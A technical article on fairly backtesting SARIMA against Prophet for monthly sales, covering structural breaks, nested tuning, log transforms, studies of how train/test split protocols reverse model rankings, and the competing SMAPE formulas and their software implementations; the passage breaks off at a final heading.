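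A hypothetical product sells exactly 100 units every month from January 2021 to April 2025. A competitor then opens next door, and sales fall to 80 in both May and June. The training data runs through the end of June.

The SARIMA model above, with θ = 0.5, forecast 100 for May, which was 20 too high. It treats half of that error as lasting, so its June forecast is 90. That is 10 too high, so the forecast falls to 85 for July and stays there through December. With θ = 0.9, the July forecast would have fallen only to 96, so how quickly SARIMA reacts depends on a coefficient estimated mostly from quieter times. With Θ = 0.6, the forecast for May 2026 drops again, to 77, because the model treats part of the previous May's fall as seasonal.

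By default, Prophet lets the trend bend only in the first 80% of the training data. Here that part of the 54 months ends in July 2024, so the trend can't bend at the time of the drop. Even a changepoint in the right month would only change the slope, while sales fell in a single step. Two least-squares fits without the seasonal curve illustrate the effect. If the prior is so strict that the trend stays a single straight line, the forecast is about 97 throughout. If the trend is flat until July 2024 and bends there, the forecast falls from 90 in July 2025 to 85 in December and 75 by December 2026, although sales have been steady at 80. A looser prior would allow a steeper fall. With the seasonal curve included, Prophet would also attribute some of the drop to its seasonal pattern for May and June.

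| Method | July forecast | December forecast | Mean error if sales stay at 80 | Mean error if sales return to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA, θ = 0.5 | 85 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| Prophet-style trend, straight | 97 | 97 | 17 | 3 |
| Prophet-style trend, one bend | 90 | 85 | 8 | 12 |
| Seasonal naive | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

The last column shows the case where a strike or a stock shortage caused the drop. Here SARIMA's quick adjustment makes its forecasts worse, and the two methods whose forecasts barely changed after the drop do best. Neither model can distinguish between the cases from two low months.

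Taylor and Letham show both kinds of failure on real data, the daily number of events created on Facebook. At the latest of their three cuts, Prophet missed a recent change in trend, but its forecast followed the new trend once it had three more months of data. Automatic ARIMA made large errors when the trend changed close to a cut. Starting from the latest values helps after a clean step like the one above, but it helps less when those values are noisy, because the model can turn a short run of low days into a long decline.

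Adding a changepoint in May 2025 to improve Prophet's fit is fair in a backtest only if the retailer would have known about the event at the cut. Taylor and Letham recommend setting changepoints by hand for events such as product launches, which makes sense in live use. But a tester who adds one after seeing a break in the full chart has given Prophet information from the future.

### What makes the comparison fair

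Both models should have the same information as well as the same cuts and holdouts. If Prophet gets a list of holidays, SARIMA should get the same dates as extra predictors, which most SARIMA software accepts. If the tester deletes an outlier from Prophet's training data because Prophet tolerates gaps, SARIMA shouldn't be trained on it either. All forecasts should be scored against the actual sales figures, never a cleaned or smoothed version.

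Equal tuning effort is hard to define, but one reasonable reading is that each model gets an automatic procedure that sees only the training window and runs again at every cut. For SARIMA, that procedure is the order search. For Prophet, it could be the default settings or a short list of alternatives, and the tester should choose between them before seeing any scores.

Automatic ARIMA searches can differ widely in the models they consider. In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, the search covered only non-seasonal models with orders up to 2, even for store sales with a strong weekly pattern, and it chose the amount of differencing by AIC. The study's only seasonal ARIMA was a fixed (1,1,1)(1,1,1)7, so its "ARIMA-Auto" results compare Prophet with a model that has no seasonal terms. The study does report all the variants separately, and it log-transformed the data for every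 model.

The models' training objectives can differ too. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that score every method by absolute error but train only the new method to minimise it, while the others minimise squared error.

### Tuning inside the training window

Tuning on the holdout can reverse a ranking. Suppose twenty versions of SARIMA all have a true SMAPE of 10%, and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the twenty will measure about 8.1% on average. Prophet, tested once with a true SMAPE of 9%, will usually score worse than that despite being the better method. Versions of the same model tend to make similar errors, so the real advantage is smaller, but it still goes to whichever model had more attempts.

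The remedy is to use two layers of cuts. *Outer cuts* produce the scores that the tester reports. *Inner cuts* lie inside each outer training window, and the tester uses them only to choose settings.

In the design with twelve monthly outer cuts, from July 2024 to June 2025, and a six-month horizon, the training window at the July 2024 cut has 43 months. An inner holdout must end by July 2024, so the last possible inner cut is January 2024. Six monthly inner cuts would run from August 2023 to January 2024, with 32 to 37 months of training data. The tester fits Prophet with, for example, four values of τ at each inner cut, averages the six scores for each value, and keeps the best. Prophet's backtesting function can do this part. The tester then refits Prophet with the chosen τ on all 43 months, forecasts August 2024 to January 2025, and scores those forecasts once. The tester repeats the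 process at the August cut, where the best τ may be different.

This takes 288 inner fits and 12 final ones, which is manageable for one monthly series. Tuning once, at the first outer cut, and keeping those settings for the rest of the test requires fewer fits. This also avoids leakage, because the first window ends before any outer holdout begins, but the settings may become outdated.

Because τ can change from cut to cut, the backtest scores Prophet together with the rule for choosing τ. The retailer will use the same combination at the end of December 2025, applying the rule to all 60 months and forecasting with the resulting τ.

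On a short series, six overlapping inner holdouts for one product rank the four settings only very roughly, and the winner may be little better than a random pick. Hyndman and Khandakar argue that a holdout often has too few errors for reliable model selection, and that a penalised measure of fit such as AIC usually works better. Taylor and Letham doubt that most histories are long enough to choose Prophet's priors by cross-validation, and prefer sensible defaults that an analyst adjusts when needed. For a single 60-month series, it is therefore reasonable to compare SARIMA with an order search against Prophet with its defaults. Inner cuts are more useful when the retailer has hundreds of similar products and can choose one τ from their pooled scores. A bad choice at the inner cuts makes Prophet's forecasts worse, but the outer scores remain valid.

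### Taking logarithms

Sales often swing in proportion to their level. A shop that sells 20% more in December sells 20 extra units when the base is 100 and 40 when it is 200. SARIMA and Prophet fit this pattern poorly if they just add a seasonal amount. Taking logarithms turns the 20% increase into a constant amount, so the tester can model log y and convert the forecasts back with the exponential function.

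If the forecast errors on the log scale are normally distributed, the log forecast μ is both the mean and the median of future log sales. Converting it back gives exp(μ), which is the median of future sales because the exponential function preserves order. The mean is higher, at exp(μ + σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the forecast error on the log scale, because the exponential function stretches high values more than low ones. SAS's *Series Transformations* makes the same distinction, noting that the median minimises the expected absolute error and the mean minimises the expected squared error.

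If the median forecast is 100 units, the mean is 104.6 with σ = 0.3 and 113.3 with σ = 0.5. The gap between the mean and the median usually widens with the lead time because the error variance grows. It also matters when the retailer adds up forecasts. A hundred independent products with a median of 100 and σ = 0.3 will sell about 10,460 units in total, but their medians add up to 10,000.

The tester should therefore convert both models' forecasts back from logs in the same way. If SARIMA's forecasts are means and Prophet's are medians, part of the difference in their scores comes from the conversion. In Hyndman's R tools, the `biasadj` option makes the bias correction, as *Ensuring forecasts stay within limits* shows. With Prophet, the tester usually takes the logs by hand and must then make the correction by hand too. The tester should also compute the errors in units sold, after converting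 back, because errors on the log and raw scales are not comparable.

Taking logs of the whole series before splitting it leaks nothing, because the logarithm has no parameters to estimate. Estimating the Box-Cox parameter λ from the full series, however, leaks information from the holdout to the model, even though the logarithm is the Box-Cox transformation with λ = 0. The choice between logs and raw data should also be made using only the training window.

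Logs also keep forecasts positive, and *Forecasting within limits* (Hyndman, 2014) recommends them for this purpose. On raw data, both Prophet and SARIMA can forecast negative values. For example, if a product sells 20 units at the cut and has been losing 4 a month, Prophet's trend reaches 0 in the fifth month and −4 in the sixth.

Lightrun's *Strategies for positive predictions*, a copy of a discussion from Prophet's code repository, compares several ways to avoid negative forecasts on an artificial daily series that declines to zero. Replacing negative forecasts with zero was the simplest, and neither logs nor Prophet's logistic growth curve did better. Most of the objections in the discussion concern the uncertainty range, which a test of point forecasts doesn't measure. For a SMAPE backtest, clipping at zero is adequate if the tester clips both models' forecasts.

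Each alternative has drawbacks. Prophet's logistic trend levels off at zero, but the seasonal part can still push the forecast below zero, and the user must also supply a maximum. The Lightrun example sets that maximum at 1.2 times the highest value in the data. In a backtest, that highest value must come from the training window, or information about future peaks leaks into the model. The log of zero is undefined, so people often use log(1 + y) when some months have no sales. A straight trend on the log scale also becomes exponential growth when the forecast is converted back to sales. A product that has been growing by 0.2 a month on the log scale gets a forecast 3.3 times its current level six months later.

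## How much the split alone can change the winner

Two testers who run SARIMA and Prophet on the same data with the same settings can still rank different models first if one scores forecasts from a single training cut and the other scores forecasts from many. The most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from air pollution studies, which face the same choice of split but compare SARIMA with a tree-based method and a naive forecast rather than with Prophet.

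### A reported reversal at one station

García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast daily levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. They forecast one to seven days ahead and used persistence as the baseline, which repeats the latest reading for every day of the horizon. They measured each model's *skill* against it:

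skill = 1 − (RMSE of the model) / (RMSE of persistence)

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error. A skill of 0.25 means the model's RMSE is 25% below that of persistence, and a negative skill means persistence had the lower RMSE.

One study first tested XGBoost on a static split, training it on data from 2017 to 2022. The study then added SARIMA and ran a rolling-origin backtest with an expanding window and 47 monthly cuts.

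| | Static split | Rolling origin |
|---|---|---|
| Period scored | 2023 | 2020–2023 |
| Skill of XGBoost over the seven horizons | 0.231 to 0.299 | −0.192 to 0.137 |
| Skill of SARIMA over the seven horizons | not tested | 0.027 to 0.203 |

In the rolling test, XGBoost did worst at one day ahead, where it failed to beat persistence at 34 of the 47 cuts. SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon. García Crespi and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking.

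The experiment doesn't quite show that the split alone changes the winner. SARIMA never ran on the static split, so the rolling test could not reverse its ranking against XGBoost. Only XGBoost and persistence ran in both tests. Persistence does overtake XGBoost at one and three days ahead, but the two tests cover different years. XGBoost had six years of training data in the static test. The rolling test also scored 2020, when XGBoost had only three years of training data, and the first of those had readings for about half of its days. Scoring the rolling forecasts for 2023 alone would have separated the effect of the split from the effect of the years.

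SARIMA's lead within the rolling test is more convincing. XGBoost was retrained at every cut, while SARIMA kept the coefficients estimated on 2017 to 2019 and was only updated with new readings. If anything, this should have put SARIMA at a disadvantage. Still, the result comes from one station, and García Crespi and colleagues did no significance tests.

### The same question at 790 stations

Kiersten Monahan and Rafael da Silva tested whether Elche was a special case in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*. They ran both kinds of test, which they call *protocols*, at 425 European stations and 365 in the United States, again with persistence, SARIMA and XGBoost and horizons of one to seven days. Both protocols score forecasts made on the same dates, at the start of each month in the last two years of the record. The static protocol fits each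 model once, and the rolling one refits it every month.

To measure how far two rankings differ, they use Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It takes every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the complete reverse of the other. The *Protocol Sensitivity Score* (PSS) averages 1 − τ over the seven horizons, so it ranges from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

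Suppose that at one day ahead the static split ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and persistence third, while the rolling test swaps the first two. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one changes, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 and 1 − τ = 0.67. If the rankings agree at the other six horizons, the PSS is 0.67/7, or about 0.095, the smallest nonzero value possible with three models and seven horizons. Half the PSS is the share of pairs that changed order, averaged over the horizons. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half the pairs on average, giving a PSS of about 1.

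At the European stations, the average PSS between the static and rolling protocols was 0.801, so about 40% of the pairs changed order. Rankings also move when a tester changes a detail within one protocol, so this figure needs a baseline. Monahan and da Silva moved the end of the training data by one or three months for the static split, and the refitting dates by 15 days for the rolling test. They also counted how often the winner changed, meaning that a different model came first on at least four of the seven horizons.

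| Stations and models | Measure | Static against rolling | Rolling, refitting dates moved | Static, end of training moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 3 models | PSS | 0.801 | 0.230 | 0.072 |
| | Winner changed | 35.3% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| US, 3 models | PSS | 0.772 | 0.237 | 0.065 |
| | Winner changed | 31.5% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Europe, 9 models | PSS | 0.540 | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| | Winner changed | 60.2% | 22.8% | 27.2% |

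With three models, switching protocol changed the winner at about a third of the stations, far more often than the smaller adjustments did. The European figure has a wide 95% interval, from 22% to 48%. Monahan and da Silva then fixed their procedure and ran it once on 791 further European stations, where the winner changed at 20.3% of the background stations and 23.1% of the traffic and industrial ones. Across all 1,216 European stations, the winner changed at roughly 27%.

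Adding six more models, including exponential smoothing, Theta and an automatic ARIMA, raised the share of changed winners to 60.2% but lowered the PSS. Both can happen because some methods, such as persistence, stay near the bottom whatever the protocol, and the PSS counts all those unchanged pairs. The models at the top of the ranking, where the tester chooses, are closer together. With nine candidates, even a small adjustment within one protocol changed the winner at about a quarter of the European stations.

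The reversal that García Crespi and colleagues described, in which XGBoost lost first place to persistence, happened at only 0.9% of the European stations. XGBoost came first under both protocols at 55.5% of them.

Monahan and da Silva also retested Elche with another compilation of the station's data, which had fewer gaps. XGBoost's one-day skill in the rolling test rose from −0.192 to +0.128. When they filtered the data more strictly to imitate the gaps in the original study, it fell to −0.148, but SARIMA did not regain its lead over XGBoost. None of the one-day differences between the three models was statistically significant. Elche prompted the whole investigation, but it seems to be one of the more stable stations in Europe. Its PSS was 0.286, meaning that three of 21 pairs changed, and its winner stayed the same at every horizon.

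### Keeping the scored targets the same

Comparing two runs that differ in one detail works only if both score the same days at the same lead times. In their first attempt, Monahan and da Silva moved the rolling test's calendar and let the scored days move with it, which mixed the effect of refitting on other dates with the effect of testing on other days. The PSS was 0.721, nearly as large as the 0.801 between protocols, so switching protocol seemed to matter little more than moving the calendar. When they moved only the refitting dates and kept the scored days and lead times the same, the PSS fell to 0.230.

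Moving the cuts in a backtest of monthly sales can change the lead time of every forecast. With a six-month horizon and cuts in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025, the backtest scores 18 months. Moving each cut back a month keeps 17 of those months but changes the lead time for all of them, so none of the 18 forecasts has a counterpart with the same month and lead time. July 2024, for example, goes from one month ahead to two. With twelve monthly cuts, the same move keeps 66 of the 72 forecasts. A tester who wants to know whether refitting every second month changes the ranking should therefore keep all twelve cuts and, at every other cut, use the old coefficients with the new data.

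Monahan and da Silva use the 0.230 to isolate the effect of the protocol, but the 0.721 they discard is at least as interesting to someone choosing a model. It comes from comparing two rolling tests at the same station, two weeks apart, between which 36% of the pairs changed order. With nine models, moving the scored days this way changed the winner at 85.9% of stations, compared with 60.2% for switching protocol.

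The likely reason is the small number of forecasts. Monthly origins over two years give about 24 errors per model at each horizon, and a different set of 24 days can easily favour a different model. The 60-month sales series has the same problem, since its twelve origins give only twelve errors per model at each horizon.

### The 637-day gap, and what remains without it

The static protocol in this study trains on only the first 75% of the data before the test period. At the median European station, this leaves a gap of about 637 days between the end of training and the start of the test. The rolling protocol has no such gap because it trains up to each refitting date. The comparison might therefore show only that models trained on older data rank differently from models trained on recent data.

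Monahan and da Silva kept the gap so that their static split would match the Elche study. To check its effect, they reran the European stations with training data that ended immediately before the test period. The average PSS fell only from 0.801 to 0.773, so the gap explains very little of the difference.

The main remaining difference is that the static models are fitted once and used for two years, while the rolling ones are refitted every month. Zanotti's results suggest that this matters for models fitted to one series at a time, which steadily lost accuracy as refits became rarer. Monahan and da Silva treat both protocols as legitimate, and in general they are, but a retailer should test SARIMA the way it will use it, with the rolling protocol if it will refit every month and the static one if it will fit once and leave the model running for two years.

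A change of winner also sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. The rankings were less stable where the models were close. The average PSS was 0.844 at the 342 stations without a statistically significant difference in accuracy and 0.624 at the 83 with one. A procedure that removes clearly inferior models kept all three at 65.3% of the combinations of station and horizon in the rolling test, but at only 9.1% on the static split. A reader who saw only the static split would have been too confident in its winner.

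It is hard to predict which series are sensitive to the split. Monahan and da Silva tried to predict the PSS from features of each series, such as its volatility, and explained only about 10% of the variation. A tester can instead rerun the backtest with a few reasonable changes and report how often the winner changes, but this helps only with the smaller adjustments. When Monahan and da Silva averaged the rankings from up to 15 runs of one protocol, the disagreement with the other protocol stayed almost unchanged, at 33% to 37% of European stations.

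### Why the length of the training data matters

Moving a cut also changes how much history the models have, and some methods need more than others. Song and Ding (2026), in *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity*, describe this with a formula for a model's expected error when it trains on the latest n observations. In simplified form:

error(n) = A + V/n + W·n²

A is the error that remains no matter how much data the model has. V/n is the error from estimating coefficients on limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. W·n² is the error from learning relationships that have since changed, and it grows as the window reaches further back. Flexible models often have a lower A and a higher V.

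Here is an invented case without drift, so W = 0. A simple model has an error of 9 + 45/n and a flexible one has 7 + 135/n, with n in months. They tie at 45 months:

| Months of training data | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10.25 | 10.75 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 54 | 9.83 | 9.50 |
| 60 | 9.75 | 9.25 |

A static split at 36 months would choose the simple model, and one at 54 months would choose the flexible one, even with no mistakes or bad luck in either test. The retailer will fit the chosen model on 60 months, so the later split gives the better answer. This is a reason not to let very early splits dominate the average, as they can with Prophet's defaults.

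When old data is misleading, the ranking can change in the opposite direction. Song and Ding forecast the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios. With a 16-month training window, a random forest had a higher out-of-sample R² than a tuned ridge regression (0.355 against 0.352). With an expanding window, the forest fell to 0.295 and the ridge regression rose to 0.360. The first gap is so small that this is barely a reversal, but the second is large. In their separate test on individual stocks, XGBoost beat the other models at every training length.

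### Searching for a favourable split

A tester can also try several splits and report the one that makes a favourite model look best. This can happen unintentionally, when the tester tries a few start dates, finds that one "works", and writes up only that one.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often choosing the split with the best result makes a useless predictor appear helpful. They compare a small regression model with a larger one that adds one useless predictor. The test is a rolling backtest that refits both models as it moves forward, and the split point is the first cut. At the 5% level, the useless predictor should appear helpful 5% of the time. If the tester tries every first cut between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and keeps the best result, this happens about 15% of the time, or nearly 22%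 with five useless predictors.

Trying hundreds of cuts only triples the error rate because the scored periods all end on the same date and overlap heavily, which makes the cuts equivalent to only about three independent tests. By comparison, twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

False positives are most likely when the first cut comes late and leaves a short test period. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the way through the data is enough to push the rate above 10%. In a series of 60 months, that range is months 48 to 54, where a tester with a six-month horizon would naturally put a single cut. The formulas assume long series, so the rates won't be exact for a series this short, but there's no reason to think a short series is safer. A test with an early first cut is also better at detecting a real improvement because it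 scores more forecasts, but its first models have little data to learn from.

Hansen and Timmermann also give a correction for a tester who has looked at every split. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value over all the splits must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. They applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model that used the *default spread*, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, looked useful only if the test period started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. The dividend yield had a smallest p-value below 0.1% and remained significant.

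Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, study the same problem for the length of the training window, and for pairs of models in which neither contains the other, such as SARIMA and Prophet. They also warn that a tester who tries only one arbitrary window may miss a real difference that shows up only at other lengths. Studies of exchange rates had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, with little to justify one over another. Rossi and Inoue propose running the test at many window lengths, taking the largest or the average result, and comparing it with a stricter threshold that allows for the search. Using this method, they found stronger evidence that economic models can forecast exchange rates.

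For an ordinary backtest, the simplest protection against choosing cuts that favor one model is to write them down before fitting anything. If a tester has already looked at several sets of cuts, the report should show the results for all of them.

### When the ranking holds

Changing the split can also leave the ranking almost unchanged. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. Their main finding is that the ranking depends heavily on whether the test scores single customers or the market total, but the horizon hardly mattered. They ran the test with a six-month horizon and eight cuts, and again with a twelve-month horizon and five cuts, leaving out one slow method. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, no method moved by more than three places,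 and the same six stayed at the top.

They also tried using one randomly chosen cut for each customer instead of up to eight. Over twenty random draws, the ranking again had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. This doesn't justify the static split, because an unusual quarter could affect only some customers when their cuts differed, but would affect all of them if they shared one cut.

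The winner can also change even when the rank correlation is 0.98. If the first and second of 24 methods swap places and nothing else changes, the correlation is still 0.999. The same six methods stayed on top, which is better evidence here than the correlation.

The number of series probably explains much of the contrast with the air-pollution results. Monahan and da Silva ranked three models separately at each station, from about two dozen forecasts per horizon. Islam and Mohammed averaged over 11,516 combinations of customer and cut, so one unusual month at one customer barely affects the result. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, found the same kind of stability in a contest to forecast Walmart sales. They repeatedly divided the products into two random halves and ranked the entries on each. With SMAPE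 averaged over all the series, the two rankings of the top five entries agreed perfectly. Both halves covered the same dates, so this shows that the ranking carries over to similar products, but not whether it would carry over to another year.

A ranking that is stable on average can still be a poor guide to the next forecast. *LiveHouse-TS*, a benchmark that scores models on newly arriving data, found its ranking of twelve models still changing over four consecutive weeks. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) used backtests to rank alternative forecasts from Chronos-2 and compared those rankings with the ones that the later data produced. Averaged over many forecast windows from the same data set, the two rankings had a typical correlation of 0.63, but for a single window it was only 0.25. A retailer with hundreds of products and a new forecast every month is closer to the averaged case, but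 one choosing between SARIMA and Prophet for a single product in the first half of 2026 has only one window to forecast, and more cuts in the backtest can't fully make up for that.

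## Computing SMAPE

For each cut, SMAPE turns the actual value and the forecast for each month of the holdout into a percentage, then averages the percentages. Several versions of the formula are in use, so two packages can give different scores for the same forecasts.

### A six-month holdout, step by step

The usual version today is

SMAPE = (100% / H) · Σ 2·|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

where y is the actual value, ŷ is the forecast, and the sum runs over the H months scored. Here is an invented holdout for July to December 2025:

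| Month | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Actual + forecast | 2 × error / sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 100 | 110 | 10 | 210 | 9.5% |
| August | 90 | 110 | 20 | 200 | 20.0% |
| September | 120 | 120 | 0 | 240 | 0.0% |
| October | 130 | 120 | 10 | 250 | 8.0% |
| November | 150 | 130 | 20 | 280 | 14.3% |
| December | 220 | 180 | 40 | 400 | 20.0% |

The six percentages add up to 71.8%, so the SMAPE is 12.0%. The division has to come before the averaging. If the tester adds up the errors and the sums first, the result is 2 × 100 / 1,580 = 12.7%. This is a reasonable measure, but it differs from SMAPE because December counts for more than July.

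For positive numbers, each month's score depends only on the ratio between forecast and actual. A forecast of twice the actual value scores 67%, three times scores 100%, and ten times scores 164%. The score never exceeds 200%. A SMAPE of 100% therefore means the forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about three, which is much worse than a reader used to ordinary percentages would expect.

### Where the versions came from

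MAPE divides each error by the actual value alone, so swapping the actual value and the forecast changes the percentage, which is larger when the forecast is too high. In an example Makridakis gave in 1993, the error is 33% if the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, but 50% if the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150. SMAPE gives 40% in both cases, so it is symmetric in this sense. It is not symmetric around a fixed actual value, since forecasts of 90 and 110 get different scores when the actual value is 100.

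*Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, traces the SMAPE formula through four versions. In the table, abs() is the absolute value.

| Version | Score for one month | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985), "adjusted MAPE" | 2·abs(y − ŷ) / (y + ŷ) | no limit in either direction |
| Flores (1986) | abs(y − ŷ) / (y + ŷ) | no limit in either direction |
| Makridakis (1993), "symmetric MAPE" | 2·abs(y − ŷ) / abs(y + ŷ) | 0 upwards, no limit |
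| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2·abs(y − ŷ) / (abs(y) + abs(ŷ)) | 0 to 2, or 0% to 200% |

Several of these authors misstated the range of their own measure. Armstrong gave it as 0 to 200 and Flores gave an upper limit of 100, but both limits hold only if no value is negative. Makridakis and Hibon's 2000 report on the M3 Competition returned to Armstrong's formula without citing him and wrongly gave a range of −200 to 200. Chen and Yang, in an unpublished working paper, were the first in this line to state the range correctly. Hyndman calls their version the most sensible one "if the sMAPE is to be used at all" and suspects that it is what Armstrong and Makridakis had meant.

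When no value is negative, three of the versions give identical scores and Flores's gives half. The M3 data were all positive, but some of the competing methods produced negative forecasts, so the choice of formula affected the published scores. Hyndman couldn't reproduce those scores with any of the definitions, so a new method's SMAPE can't be reliably compared with the figures printed in the M3 report. He points out that the R package Mcomp contains the forecasts submitted to the competition, so a tester can rescore them all with a single formula.

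### When a forecast falls below zero

Suppose a product sells 10 units in a month. The versions agree on any forecast of zero or more, and then they separate:

| Forecast | Chen and Yang | Makridakis | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| −5 | 200% | 600% | 600% |
| −10 | 200% | division by zero | division by zero |
| −15 | 200% | 1,000% | −1,000% |
| −100 | 200% | 244% | −244% |

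Armstrong's version gives the forecast of −15 a score far below zero, which is better than the zero a perfect forecast gets. One such month can decide a backtest. If a method scores 10% in five months and −1,000% in the sixth, its average is −158%, and it ranks ahead of a method that made no errors. Chen and Yang's formula gives the first method an average of 42%.

Makridakis's version avoids negative scores, but it gives the forecast of −100 a better score than the forecast of −5. Its scores are highest when the forecast and the actual value nearly sum to zero, because the denominator is then close to zero.

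Chen and Yang's version also has a weakness, but a milder one. When the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, |y − ŷ| equals |y| + |ŷ|, so the score is 200% whether the forecast is −1 or −1,000. If actual sales are above zero, replacing negative forecasts with zero leaves this score unchanged and makes the Armstrong and Makridakis scores match it. Clipping both models' forecasts at zero therefore removes all disagreement between the versions except Flores's factor of two.

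Clipping doesn't help if the data themselves can be negative. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) compared four simple methods on three series, including Walt Disney Corporation's monthly stock returns. They used the M3 definition, and some of the "absolute" percentage errors were negative. MASE was the only measure they tried that gave usable values for all three series. Chen and Yang's formula stays between 0% and 200% even when data are negative, but it gives the worst possible score to a forecast of −0.1% when the return is 0.1%. An error measure that doesn't divide by the values being forecast is better for returns or for sales net of refunds.

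### Months with no sales

If a month has no sales and the forecast is not zero, the formula becomes 2|ŷ| / |ŷ|, which is 200%. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, lists this among the reasons for not using SMAPE at all. A forecast of one unit and a forecast of a thousand units get the same score, although the second leaves the retailer with 999 more unsold items.

If the forecast is zero as well, the formula asks for 0/0, which has no value. The tester, or more often the software, can count the month as 0%, leave it out of the average, or return "not a number" (NaN) for the whole score. The first two look harmless, but they can put different methods first. Suppose a product has no sales in two of the six months. Method A forecasts zero for both, while method B forecasts zero for one of them and a single unit for the other:

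| | Two months without sales | Each of the other four months | SMAPE, 0/0 counted as 0% | SMAPE, 0/0 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0/0 and 0/0 | 65% | 43% | 65% |
| Method B | 0/0 and 200% | 20% | 47% | 56% |

Leaving out the undefined months removes the months in which a method correctly forecast zero, and method A had more of these. Counting them as 0% error seems better because those forecasts were perfect. It also keeps the number of months the same for every method.

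Rounding can also change the SMAPE of a series that contains zeros. SARIMA and Prophet hardly ever forecast exactly zero. For a month without sales, a forecast of 0.01 units scores 200%, but it scores 0% if the tester first rounds it to whole units. Clipping negative forecasts to zero has a similar effect, because a forecast of −2 then also scores 0%. In a six-month holdout, one such month changes the SMAPE by 33 percentage points, which is more than most differences between SARIMA and Prophet. A tester whose series contains zeros should probably not rank methods by SMAPE.

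### What the software returns

A retailer comparing SARIMA with Prophet will often fit them in different libraries, each with its own error functions. Prophet's diagnostics calculate SMAPE with Chen and Yang's formula, which gives a fraction between 0 and 2. The formula appears in the R code that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2021, and Prophet's *smape*, a manual page from January 2026, still cites it. The 2021 code skips MAPE, with a message, if any actual value is practically zero. It has no such check for SMAPE, so a single 0/0 turns the result for that lead time into NaN. By default, Prophet returns a table of scores by lead time, and the tester has to set `rolling_window` to 1 to get a single score for all the forecasts.

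Nixtla makes statsforecast, a popular Python library that includes automatic ARIMA, and a companion scoring library, utilsforecast. According to Nixtla's *Losses*, the SMAPE in utilsforecast has no factor of 2 and runs from 0% to 100%. Prophet's own diagnostics use the 200% scale, so a tester who scores SARIMA with utilsforecast and Prophet with its diagnostics could easily pick the wrong model. If SARIMA's SMAPE is 14% on the 200% scale and Prophet's is 10%, the reported scores are 0.07 for SARIMA and 0.10 for Prophet, which makes SARIMA look more accurate.

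Omitting the factor of 2 halves every score, so it doesn't change the ranking as long as one function scores both models. But the documentation doesn't always make clear which scale a function uses. *PyTorch Losses*, from the documentation for Nixtla's neural forecasting library, prints the formula without the 2 and gives a range of 0% to 200%, although that formula can't exceed 100%.

sktime, another Python library, has a different trap. In sktime's *mean_absolute_percentage_error*, one function computes both measures, and it returns MAPE unless the tester sets `symmetric=True`. For the six-month holdout above, MAPE is 11.9% and SMAPE 12.0%, so nobody would notice the mistake from the size of the number.

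General-purpose packages also differ in how they scale SMAPE and handle 0/0. TorchMetrics' *Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error (SMAPE)* sets a tiny minimum for the denominator, so 0/0 counts as zero. Its current documentation gives the range as 0 to 2, while an older edition gives 0 to 1 for the same formula. PerMetrics' *SMAPE* offers four functions, with and without the factor of 2 and the percentage sign, and all of them count 0/0 as zero. Oracle's *sMAPE* uses the 100% scale. *smape*, an R function for regression models, returns NaN by default when the measure is undefined. Testers who write the formula themselves in pandas, a Python library for tables, will usually drop the 0/0 months without knowing it, because pandas skips missing values when taking a mean.

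Applied to the six-month holdout, the documented formulas give these results:

| Software | Score | Highest possible score | Zero against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.120 | 2 | NaN in the 2021 R code |
| Nixtla (utilsforecast) | 0.060 | 1 | not documented |
| sktime, default setting | 0.119 (MAPE) | no limit | not documented |
| sktime, `symmetric=True` | 0.120 | 2 | not documented |
| TorchMetrics | 0.120 | 2 | 0 |
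| PerMetrics, `SMAPE` | 12.0 | 200 | 0 |
| Oracle | 6.0 | 100 | not documented |

A tester can check a SMAPE function without relying on its documentation by scoring three invented months, one at a time. An actual value of 10 with a forecast of 0 gives the top of the scale, which is 2, 200, 1 or 100. An actual value of 10 with a forecast of −15 gives the same number under Chen and Yang's formula, five times that number under Makridakis's, and a negative number under Armstrong's. An actual value of 0 with a forecast of 0 shows how the function handles 0/0. The tester should also score this last pair together with an ordinary month to see whether the function averages over two months or one.

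### What a report has to state

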